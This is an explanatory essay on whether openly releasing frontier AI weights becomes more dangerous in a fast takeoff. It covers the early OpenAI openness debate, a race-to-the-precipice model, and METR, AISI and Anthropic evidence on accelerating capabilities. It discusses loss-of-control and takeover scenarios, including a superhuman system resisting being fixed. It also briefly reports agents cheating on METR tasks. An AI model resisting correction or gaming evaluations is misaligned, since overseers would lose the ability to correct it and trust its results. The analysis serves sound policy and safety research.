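# Is it dangerous to release frontier AI model weights openly if capabilities rise quickly?

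## What is published when a model is released openly, and what is a fast takeoff?

A modern AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, consists mainly of numbers called weights, which determine how it responds to what a user gives it. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts billions of these weights until the model produces good text, code or answers. Some developers keep the weights on their own computers and let people use the model over the internet. Others post the weights online, where anyone can download them, run the model on suitable hardware and change how it behaves.

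Whether developers should be free to release model weights openly is politically contested. In July 2026, more than seventy companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The signatories acknowledged that the risks are real but argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Anthropic, which makes Claude, did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote days later that open weights seemed at least as likely to hinder the development of safeguards as to help it.

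Most of that debate concerns models that already exist. The question is harder if AI systems go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months, because developers would be deciding what to release while capabilities were changing rapidly, and nobody can take a release back. Whether speed makes openness more dangerous depends on what developers publish in an open release and on what a takeoff is.

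### The parts of a model

Developers can publish four things. Knowledge is the cheapest to share, usually through a paper that describes the model's architecture (the arrangement of its calculations) and training methods. Other laboratories can apply those ideas to their own models, but they still have to write the software, gather the data and pay for the computing. For a leading model, this costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than a hundred experts helped to prepare.

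Training code is the software that produces a model's weights from data. It saves a recipient much of the engineering work and supplies details that papers leave out. It is easy to confuse with inference code, which only runs an already trained model. Bengio and colleagues note that Meta released its Llama models with inference code but no training code.

Training data is the text and other material from which a model learned. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that access to this data may help outsiders explain the model's outputs, but that replicating the model requires almost all of its components and knowledge of how the developer put them together.

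Training produces the weights, and someone who has them can run the model at once without the data, the training code or the training budget. They can also fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on a modest set of new examples to change how it behaves. This takes far less computing than the original training. However, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary*, users cannot reproduce a model from scratch without the code and data. A company that publishes only the weights therefore gives others full use of the model but reveals fairly little about how it was made.

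Most openly released models are not open source, though the press usually calls them that. Open-source software comes with everything a programmer needs to rebuild it, under a licence that permits nearly any use. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Some releases are complete. A Swiss public consortium, for example, published the weights, data and training code of a national model. But the typical release is an open-weight model, which means that anyone may download the weights, even if the developer keeps the rest private.

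Many such releases carry a licence that forbids certain uses, but a licence only restrains people who intend to obey it. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's models even though the licence explicitly prohibited this. They conclude that technical access to the weights matters more for governance than the legal terms.

Closed models, whose weights the developer keeps, also vary in how much access they give outsiders. Bengio and colleagues describe a scale that starts with models no outsider can use, followed by models people can reach only through an app, models programmers can call from their own software, and services that let customers fine-tune a model. Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour considerably, but the altered weights stay on the developer's machines. The next step on the scale, releasing the weights themselves, is the one that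 matters for control.

### What a developer can do afterwards

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support developing biological weapons. According to CBS News, it banned the accounts, reported them, and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. It could do all this because the requests had passed through a system that Anthropic runs. The table compares a developer's position in the two cases.

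| Action | Model offered as a service | Copy that someone has downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor use | The developer can inspect requests and answers on its own system | The developer sees nothing of a private copy |
| Refuse requests | The developer can put filters around the model as well as training it to decline | Whoever runs the copy chooses the filters, and can try to train the refusals away |
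| Patch a flaw | One change reaches every user | The developer can post a new version, which holders of the old one may ignore |
| Ban a user | The developer closes the account | There is no account to close |
| Withdraw the model | The developer switches it off | The developer can take down its own download page |

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which proposes keeping the most capable tier of models closed, says that a developer also gives up the power to set rate limits and investigate abuse. Without the developer's cooperation or knowledge, the new holder can combine the model with others, compress it to need less computing power, build it into an agent that operates software tools, and pass the result on. The paper argues that after a release it is no longer enough to ask whether the model is safe as shipped, because its effects depend on what everyone with a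 copy does with it.

A closed developer may fail to use its powers to stop misuse. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) says that such developers can restrict or block malicious users "in theory", and the Anthropic case supports that qualification, since the company could ban those accounts only after it had noticed them. An open-weight developer can also run its model as a service and monitor it there as closely as a closed developer can, but it cannot make people use that service. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that measures such as monitoring and user bans depend on control over access, so nobody can apply them universally once the weights are public.

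The loss is permanent because weights are files. Every copy works as well as the original, and a single surviving copy is enough to restart distribution. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete a model, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual malicious users. Deletion does little to stop a determined person, who can find a copy on another site or save one before the deletion. The developer also cannot know how many copies exist.

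A developer that keeps a model closed this year can release it next year, but it can't undo an open release. (A closed model's weights could also be stolen, though as of December 2025 there was no confirmed public case of this.) That gives some reason to wait when in doubt, but waiting has drawbacks too, and some of what people value in open weights comes from their permanence. A hospital or a small company can build on a downloaded model knowing that no supplier will alter it, raise its price or retire it. It can also keep its data in-house. Researchers can study the model's internals, including for safety work such as AISI's, and speakers of languages with no commercial market can adapt the model for their own use.

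In late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep their most capable models closed, while the leading open-weight models come mostly from Chinese companies, including Moonshot AI with its Kimi series, DeepSeek, and Z.ai with its GLM series. Mozilla found on 1 September that closed models held the top four places on one widely used index and open-weight models held the next four. OpenAI, Google and Meta also publish open-weight models, so the terms "open" and "closed" fit individual models better than companies.

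### Takeoff

These rankings cover only the public frontier, meaning the most capable models that developers have released. Developers also have an internal frontier of models still in the laboratory. A fast takeoff would probably begin with these internal models.

A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having a modest influence on the world to an overwhelming one. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured its speed in clock time: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed an economic test in 2018, under which a takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling within four years before it first doubles within one year. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) compares the two definitions and examines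 whether history contains anything faster than Christiano's "slow". It reports two apparent cases, both before 3000 BC. One was around the beginning of agriculture, and the records for it are sparse.

Even a "slow" takeoff on this test involves the economy doubling in four years, which means growth of about 19 per cent a year, several times the pace of the modern world economy. The test can also miss the event that matters here, because a laboratory might have systems far more capable than its own researchers some time before those systems raise output in any factory or office.

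*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that compresses years of AI advances into months or less. Its authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They examine a software feedback loop in which AI systems improve the algorithms and training of their successors, which then do the same work faster. They add that companies use the relevant systems internally first, so much of this could happen out of public view.

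The essay *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* gives a simple version of the loop, in which an early coding model does 1 per cent of the work of creating a new AI, a later one does 5 per cent, and a still later one does half. If we assume that the AI's share takes no time and that humans do the rest at their old pace, a project in which AI does a share *s* of the work finishes 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. The speedup is negligible at 1 per cent, twofold at 50 per cent and tenfold at 90 per cent. Real laboratories face delays that this arithmetic leaves out (a large training run can take three months or more, as Chan and colleagues note), but it shows how a takeoff can be continuous, with no sudden breakthrough, and still become fast.

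For decisions about releases, the useful definition of a fast takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI in months or less. Older texts call this a "hard takeoff". If it took only minutes or days, as in Bostrom's definition, there would be almost no time for anyone to publish anything along the way, and only earlier releases would matter. If it took several months, developers might have to decide repeatedly whether to release a model openly. A slow takeoff would take many years, giving institutions time to learn from one generation of models before the next arrives.

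The point at which a takeoff starts is hard to define precisely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, defines human-level AI as systems that do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, across a wide range of domains. Systems may surpass human experts in mathematics or hacking long before they meet that standard. An open release could therefore make a dangerous ability in one field available before a takeoff has begun by this general definition.

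### Speed, control and two kinds of harm

How fast AI progresses and whether people keep control of it are separate questions. If progress were very fast, society would have little time to prepare for what people chose to do with AI, even if every system did exactly what its operators wanted. Control could also be lost slowly, if companies and governments came to rely on AI for decisions until nobody could overrule it. Bengio and colleagues call this passive loss of control. The essay *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* concludes that a slow takeoff is on the whole more likely to end well, though it is not unambiguously safer.

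Chan and colleagues list growth that outpaces society and the loss of human oversight as distinct risks, but explain that one can contribute to the other because, as people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to catch mistakes and lose the expertise to do so. AI could also speed up safety research along with everything else, which would help people keep control. Defining a fast takeoff to include loss of control would assume an answer to the empirical question of how strongly the two are linked.

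The harms at issue also come in two kinds. Misuse is harm that people do deliberately with a model, such as breaking into a company's network or planning a biological attack, and it can happen even when the model works perfectly. Loss of control is when a system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop or correct. Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree widely about its severe forms. Some find them implausible, while others think outcomes as bad as human extinction are possible. Bengio and colleagues argue that a system would need the ability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that ability, and a setting that gave it the opportunity.

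Some cases involve both misuse and loss of control. For example, a person might deliberately let a system run without human control, out of malice or because they believe humans ought not to control it. When weights are open, the risk of misuse depends on who gains an ability they lacked, while the risk of loss of control also depends on how many separate operators run the system, how careful they are, and whether anyone could shut down every copy.

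None of this yet shows that speed makes a release worse. A fast takeoff might be dangerous whether or not anyone publishes weights, and a release might be harmful at any speed. The quantity to look at is the marginal risk of the release, the harm it adds to what people could already do without it. Call the expected harm *H*. At a given speed of progress the marginal risk is

*M*(speed) = *H*(release, speed) − *H*(no release, speed).

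*M* can be negative if a release helps defenders more than attackers. The comparison holds the model, its abilities and its safeguards fixed, and varies only the pace of progress around it. If faster progress also led developers to publish stronger models, that effect would be counted separately. The question is whether the same release carries more expected harm when progress is faster, that is, whether *M*(fast) is greater than *M*(slow).

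## Why was openness thought dangerous if takeoff is fast?

OpenAI, which now keeps its best models closed, began by promising openness. A group including Sam Altman and Elon Musk founded it as a non-profit in December 2015. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. According to the press release, which Conn (2015) reprinted the same day in *OpenAI Announced*, OpenAI's founders wanted AI to be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same phrase from OpenAI's website, where the statement now lacks the word "safely".

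OpenAI's founders thought of openness as a safety measure. Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that many AIs were probably better than a few. Levy asked whether a "Dr. Evil" could use what OpenAI gave away. Altman replied that most people are good and together contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would likewise work to stop the occasional bad actor. He feared a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else, with nothing to counteract it. This reasoning assumes that the many AIs would be roughly equal in strength and would do what their users wanted.

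### The reply to OpenAI

Six days after the launch, the blogger Scott Alexander (2015) rejected both assumptions in *Should AI Be Open?*. He imagined a 1920s in which elites fear that one country will monopolise atomic weapons because uranium is scarce. Their physicists find a bomb that anyone can build from the parts of a Model T car, and they send the instructions to every household. But a bomb built slightly wrong destroys the hemisphere. Sharing the instructions prevents a monopoly, but the greater danger was always that somebody would build the bomb wrong.

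For AI, Alexander replaced Dr. Evil with two other characters. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could escape control, and will test hers for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral only wants to finish first, and would win a fair race by skipping the tests. The hope had been that the best researchers would join Dr. Good and give her an advantage. But if she publishes her work before she has made it safe, Dr. Amoral can download it and run it immediately, so the most careless person in the world decides when the AI is first run.

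Alexander then argued that AI might go from below human ability to far above it very quickly. By his count, it took about twenty million years to get from cows to the first hominids with spears, and only tens of thousands more to get from there to nuclear weapons. He suspected that human brains are limited by constraints computers don't have, such as the width of the birth canal. Once researchers had the basic principles, he thought, the rest might be a matter of simulating more neurons. The evolutionary comparison is suggestive at best, because evolution was not directed at building intelligence and engineers may progress at a different pace.

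Alexander also worried that people might lose control of AI. If Google Maps sends drivers off a cliff, Google can fix it, but a system smarter than its makers might resist being fixed. A fast takeoff makes this worse, because a system only as intelligent as a cow has few options, and its good behavior in tests is little evidence of how it would behave with many more. Alexander conceded that if AI moved slowly through the human range, people would probably have many comparable systems and could adjust them until the systems cooperated. He wrote that OpenAI's approach made the most sense in that case.

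On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, sent the essay to Musk and warned that open-sourcing AI might increase the risk to the world. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied that open-sourcing everything would be dangerous in a hard takeoff if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI. "Someone unscrupulous" who had enormous computing power could then easily use the published work to create an unsafe system, and that system would take off. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces his reply from court records.

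Sutskever did not dispute the reasoning, and concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. The "Open" in its name, he wrote, meant that everyone should share the benefits. He added that publishing the science was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". The founders had planned for exceptions before the launch. In November 2015 Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. So the two sides disagreed less about the principle than their public statements suggested. They differed mainly about when secrecy should begin.

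### The argument as premises

Alexander's essay and Sutskever's email together give an argument with four premises:

1. **Fast takeoff.** AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it in months or less.
2. **Unsafe is easier.** Building a powerful system without reliable control takes less time or effort than building one with it.
3. **Recipients can lead.** Someone who obtains the published material can turn it into a system at or beyond the frontier.
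4. **No one can stop them in time.** Other developers, governments and other AIs cannot intervene before the system is out of reach.

The conclusion is that open publication makes it more likely that the first far-superhuman system will be one that nobody controls.

If takeoff is slow, a careless recipient may still build an unsafe system, but its lead over everyone else grows gradually, and others have years to notice and respond. Publication might still do harm, but the speed of progress would not be the reason.

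If safe AI is as easy to build as unsafe AI, Dr. Amoral loses his advantage, and the argument no longer gives a reason to expect a loss of control. But misuse remains possible, and a fast takeoff could make it much worse. Alexander says that if an AI could overtake the American military in a very short time while remaining well-behaved, Dr. Evil would be a real concern after all, and nobody should give him the research.

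If recipients cannot turn published material into a leading system, publication has little effect on who first builds superhuman AI. They can still use the released model as it is, and a model good enough to help with a biological attack would be dangerous even in the hands of someone who could never improve it.

Finally, other people might be able to stop the recipient, as Altman hoped. The harm would then be limited to what happens before they succeed. A fast takeoff makes success less likely because it leaves less time, but other factors matter too. A developer that is well ahead might contain a careless rival even within weeks, and people might fail to stop even a slowly improving system if thousands of operators were running copies of it.

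The argument also needs two assumptions that Alexander and Sutskever left mostly unstated. The first is that the developer is more careful than those who would receive its work. If the leading laboratory is as reckless as any downloader, its secrecy protects people much less. Alexander himself had doubts about this assumption, because people in the field had told him that various teams led by Dr. Amorals were already rushing ahead. The second is that recipients would not soon get the same material elsewhere. Both assumptions affect the marginal risk of publishing, because they determine how much danger there would be if the developer published nothing.

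### What a lead pays for

Bostrom (2016) knew of no earlier academic work on the question. His paper, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, published in *Global Policy* in 2017, treats openness as several separate choices. He thought sharing safety techniques was plainly good, as long as it did not reveal too much else. He also welcomed openness about a developer's goals, values and governance, because it builds trust and tends to favour projects whose aims many people share. He thought openness about capabilities had mixed effects, because it helps society prepare but may also intensify competition. His main concern was the release of scientific results, algorithms and source code, which he expected to do good in the near term and possibly great harm in the final stages before superintelligence.

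This scheme has no separate entry for trained weights. The closest case in the early debate is probably one that Krakovna (2016) discussed in *Clopen AI*. She considered papers and data less dangerous to share than code, because it is hard to reconstruct a working program from them. But she thought that releasing everything needed to run a human-level AI would be extremely unsafe, since anyone with enough computing power could start it and it would be difficult to shut down. An open-weight release is similar in that it gives the recipient something that works.

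Bostrom argues that openness narrows the gaps between developers. If they all have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them end up close behind the leader. The size of the lead matters because some safety work may be possible only once the rest of the system exists. In his example, designing and testing a control method takes six months after the AI is otherwise finished. A developer with a one-year lead could do this work and still be first, but one with a two-month lead would finish four months behind a rival that skipped it.

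A lead can also let a developer choose a safer but weaker system. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer far ahead could accept that handicap for a while and use the time to find a better method or negotiate a global agreement. In a close race, the developer might lose its lead by making the same choice. The more teams there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will proceed without adequate safeguards.

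This reasoning requires only that the safety work take longer than the lead lasts, so it doesn't strictly depend on a fast takeoff. But falling behind is more serious in a fast takeoff. In a slow one, a careful developer that falls four months behind may lose customers and catch up later, whereas in a fast one the careless rival's system could be far beyond human ability in that time. Bostrom's analysis therefore supports the second and fourth premises more directly than the first.

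He also gives several reasons in favour of openness:

- It makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits of advanced AI.
- Outside researchers can work on the real systems. Bostrom thinks this may help safety more than capability, because it is easier for a team to fool itself about whether its AI is safe than about whether it works. Outsiders may also care more about the public good.
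- If developers expect to share in the benefits even when they lose, they have less reason to race.
- Faster progress brings the benefits sooner. Almost 1 per cent of the human population dies each year, so this counts for a good deal if one gives priority to people now alive.

Bostrom was less convinced by the idea that many AIs would keep one another in check. Openness makes it more likely that AIs will be built from the same code, in which case they might share the same flaw. A balance among AIs would also not necessarily favour people. He pointed out that competition among modern humans did not protect the other hominid species that once lived alongside them.

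Bostrom thought that if advanced AI was still far off, a developer might get the benefits of both openness and secrecy by publishing early and closing later, since its early results would have spread anyway by the time they mattered. This was also Sutskever's plan. But a promise of openness that a developer can withdraw at the critical moment gives little assurance that it will share the benefits of advanced AI. Bostrom called his conclusions tentative, but on balance he judged that a closer race would increase existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster.

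### A model of the race

Bostrom drew on a mathematical model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions reduce a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

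A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

Suppose two teams have *μ* = 1.5 and *e* = 1, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e*. But the team already wins half the time, and making those wins less safe lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/2. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(2*e*) = 0.75. Both teams settle at that level of safety, and the chance of disaster is 25 per cent.

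Now suppose the teams know everything and have capabilities of 1.2 and 0.9. A rival that abandoned all precautions would score 0.9, so the leader can stay ahead only if its safety level is no higher than 0.3, the size of its lead. The chance of disaster is then 70 per cent, whereas with a lead of 0.6 it would have been 40 per cent. This is a simple case of Bostrom's point that a larger lead leaves more room for safety.

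Averaging over all the capabilities that the teams might have, the formulas in the paper give the following chances of disaster.

| Teams | Maximum capability *μ* | Enmity *e* | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

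Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know about capabilities. When teams know only their own, the weak ones take risks to make up for their weakness. When every team knows all teams' capabilities, the leader takes risks whenever its closest rival is near. In every row of the table, the race is safest when teams know no one's capabilities, including their own. With less enmity, though, it can be safer for teams to know about one another than only about themselves.

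Openness could affect several variables in the model, though it is not one itself. It might bring in more teams, reveal how capable each one is, and reduce *μ* by making the teams more alike, and in these examples all three changes raise the risk. It could also reduce enmity, which always lowers the risk in the model. Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies and discoveries among the ways to build trust. If two teams with *μ* = 1.5 went from complete ignorance to complete knowledge while their enmity fell from 1 to 0.5, the chance of disaster would rise only from 25 to 30 per cent. The model therefore does not determine whether openness is harmful overall, which depends on whether sharing makes competitors friendlier by more than it makes them evenly matched.

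The model can't show that speed makes openness worse, either, because it doesn't include time and it assumes that the first AI is decisive and that the losers cannot intervene. Those assumptions suit a very fast takeoff but might be badly wrong for a slow one. The percentages depend on values of *μ* and *e* that nobody has measured, so they are useful for seeing the direction of each factor's effect, but not as forecasts.

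### What the early critics got wrong

In August 2026 Alexander revised his position in a footnote to *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on his current blog, Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that he and others had objected to OpenAI's plan because they did not yet know about compute (the computing power that AI needs), training, or scaling (improving models by making them larger and training them on more data). They had assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, in which case anyone with an open model could have been their own frontier laboratory. He says that people can now use an open model but not improve it.

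This gives up the premise that recipients can lead. Emails from the time suggest that people inside OpenAI had made a similar mistake. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that nobody could yet build AI because key ideas were missing, and that massive computer clusters helped but mattered less. OpenAI (2024) dates its change of mind to early 2017, when its leaders began to calculate how much computing a human-level AI might take and realised they would need billions of dollars a year. In January 2018 a correspondent whose name is masked told Musk that other laboratories could copy a published algorithm almost immediately, but that algorithms were "inert without the scale", according to emails that sdan (2024) posted online. The correspondent concluded that OpenAI's open research might mostly be helping Google.

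Alexander's account of the early critics is slightly unfair, because they did consider computing power. Sutskever's unscrupulous builder had an overwhelming amount of hardware, Bostrom named computing power as one of the main remaining differences between developers who shared their code, and Alexander himself had Dr. Amoral put the downloaded plans into a supercomputer. Alexander also guessed in 2015 that the way to get from human-level AI to superintelligence might be to simulate ten times as many neurons, but he didn't foresee how expensive that would be.

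The third premise therefore applies to fewer recipients, though it may still hold for some. Few people who download a model could train its successor, but a rival company or a government with enough computing power might be able to. A smaller group of possible Dr. Amorals is easier to watch and bargain with, but the original argument requires only one.

What developers publish has also changed since 2015. Someone who downloads weights doesn't have to pay for the training, as someone who downloads an algorithm still does. Whether people with a modest budget can improve a released model much is an empirical question, but Alexander's statement that they cannot improve upon one is probably too strong, because fine-tuning is cheap.

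Alexander now says he is neutral on open weights. He worries more about misuse than about an AI takeover that starts from an open model, and he would wait to impose restrictions until a first serious incident creates demand for them. He estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open ones. He expects this lead to give aligned closed systems, meaning ones that reliably act as people intend, time to warn of dangerous open models and prepare for them. But the lead only helps if the closed systems are aligned, and in the same essay he writes that nobody currently knows how to align AI.

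## How fast are capabilities arriving, and is AI speeding up its own development?

When Alexander and Sutskever based their arguments on a fast takeoff, the idea was mostly guesswork. Researchers have since measured what successive AI models can do and found very rapid progress. Anthropic has also begun to publish figures on how much of its own research AI does. Progress there has recently sped up, probably in large part because of AI. A takeoff would also require this acceleration to sustain itself, and the evidence is still divided on whether it will.

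### How long a task can a model finish?

The best-known measurement is the time horizon, which the non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs. A model with a two-hour horizon at 50 per cent should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model usually finishes sooner than the person would.

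METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the times in which they succeed. It then has an AI agent try each task six times, and checks for runs in which the agent passed by cheating. Finally, it fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

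*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, and *β* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *P* is one half.

The length of task a model can complete depends heavily on the success rate required. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR estimated that the best public models of early 2026 could complete tasks that take a skilled person about 12 hours with 50 per cent success, but only tasks of about an hour and a half with 80 per cent success.

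METR originally reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In 2026 it revised the test, raising the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and recalculated the doubling times. The last column shows the growth rates these new times imply.

| Period of model releases | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Growth per year, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
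| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The figures of seven months and about four months differ mainly because they cover different periods. The long-run figure stayed the same, while recent models improved faster than the long-run average on both sets of tasks. The revision also made the recent trend steeper, partly because it lowered the scores of two versions of GPT-4, by 35 and 57 per cent, and raised that of GPT-5 by 55 per cent. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones, so the choice of tasks may explain some of the steeper trend.

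The test has also become too easy for the best models. Only 31 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for only five of them; the rest are estimates. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's figure of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours, so the apparent acceleration around its release could be a statistical artefact. METR regards anything above 16 hours as unreliable. It put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, at 16 hours or more, and by August it had published no figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or for Claude Opus 4.7. Cheating adds to the uncertainty. Metavert reports that METR's reviewers rejected at least 16 per cent of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

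### The jump in hacking ability

Britain's AISI has applied the same method to cybersecurity. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the length of tasks models completed half the time grew from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. AISI estimated a doubling time of about eight months and called this an upper bound.

In February 2026 AISI shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The new figure was for 80 per cent reliability and covered the period since late 2024, when developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than this faster trend predicted. They solved nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, although AISI limited how much text they could process on each. Without the limit,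 their success rates would have been too high for AISI to calculate a horizon.

AISI also tests whether models can carry out long attacks on simulated company networks from an initial foothold. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three. Mythos Preview also completed an attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. AISI cautioned that these results do not show how the models would perform against real companies that were defending themselves.

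It could not tell whether the jump was a single break or the start of a faster trend. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and concluded that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Even a single break of that size would leave defenders about seven months less to prepare than the trend suggested. A takeoff would require more such gains at ever shorter intervals.

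### How much AI research does AI do?

Such gains might come from AI that helps to build its successors. *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 Anthropic paper, gives internal evidence of this. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's production software in May 2026, up from a few per cent in early 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. By the third quarter, that multiple had passed 45, according to Anthropic's securities filing of October 2026.

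Code is a poor measure of research, and Anthropic wrote that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, estimates how much research might speed up. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, their output in a standard economic model rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. But research also requires computing power for experiments. If labour has a weight of 0.55 and computing power 0.45, as another researcher has suggested, research speeds up by a factor of 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8.

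The same formula gives a speedup of about 2.9 when code output rises 45-fold. Progress at Anthropic has probably accelerated by less than that, as METR's later investigation suggests. Kwa says the formula might overestimate the speedup because AI may write longer code to do the same job, and because it makes it easy to write programs that nobody would have bothered with before.

An internal Anthropic test measures research work more directly: Claude has to make the code that trains a model run as fast as possible. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times a year later. An experienced person needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

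Anthropic also looked for signs of research judgment. It collected 129 moments from real work when a person had taken a poor detour, and asked models for the next step. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested a better step than the person had taken in 51 per cent of cases, and Mythos Preview, about six months later, did so in 64 per cent. This is progress, but the sample favours the models because it consists of human mistakes, so it doesn't show that Claude would choose better than researchers in ordinary work.

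In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, supervised by people, led under 1 per cent of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. The estimate is based on ratings from Anthropic's own models. If that 26 per cent took no time and the rest went at its usual pace, the work as a whole would be only 1.35 times as fast. Most of the benefit so far probably comes from AI helping people with work they still lead, which is also what Anthropic's staff told METR.

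### Has the pace doubled?

Anthropic treats it as a warning sign if progress becomes twice as fast as it was before AI began to accelerate it. According to SiliconANGLE, the company's August 2026 risk report found that progress had not reached this threshold, but Anthropic was less confident of this than before. The report covered events only up to 15 July, the blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

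METR published a higher estimate on 5 November, after eleven weeks of examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It found that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The company had made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old rate. METR also judged that the August report had understated the acceleration overall, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

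These findings are more compatible than they seem. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI had caused about 80 per cent of it. If the pace rose by 90 per cent and AI caused 80 per cent of that rise, AI alone brought it to about 1.7 times the old pace. That is less than a doubling, but the uncertainty is large enough that the true figure could be above or below two. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

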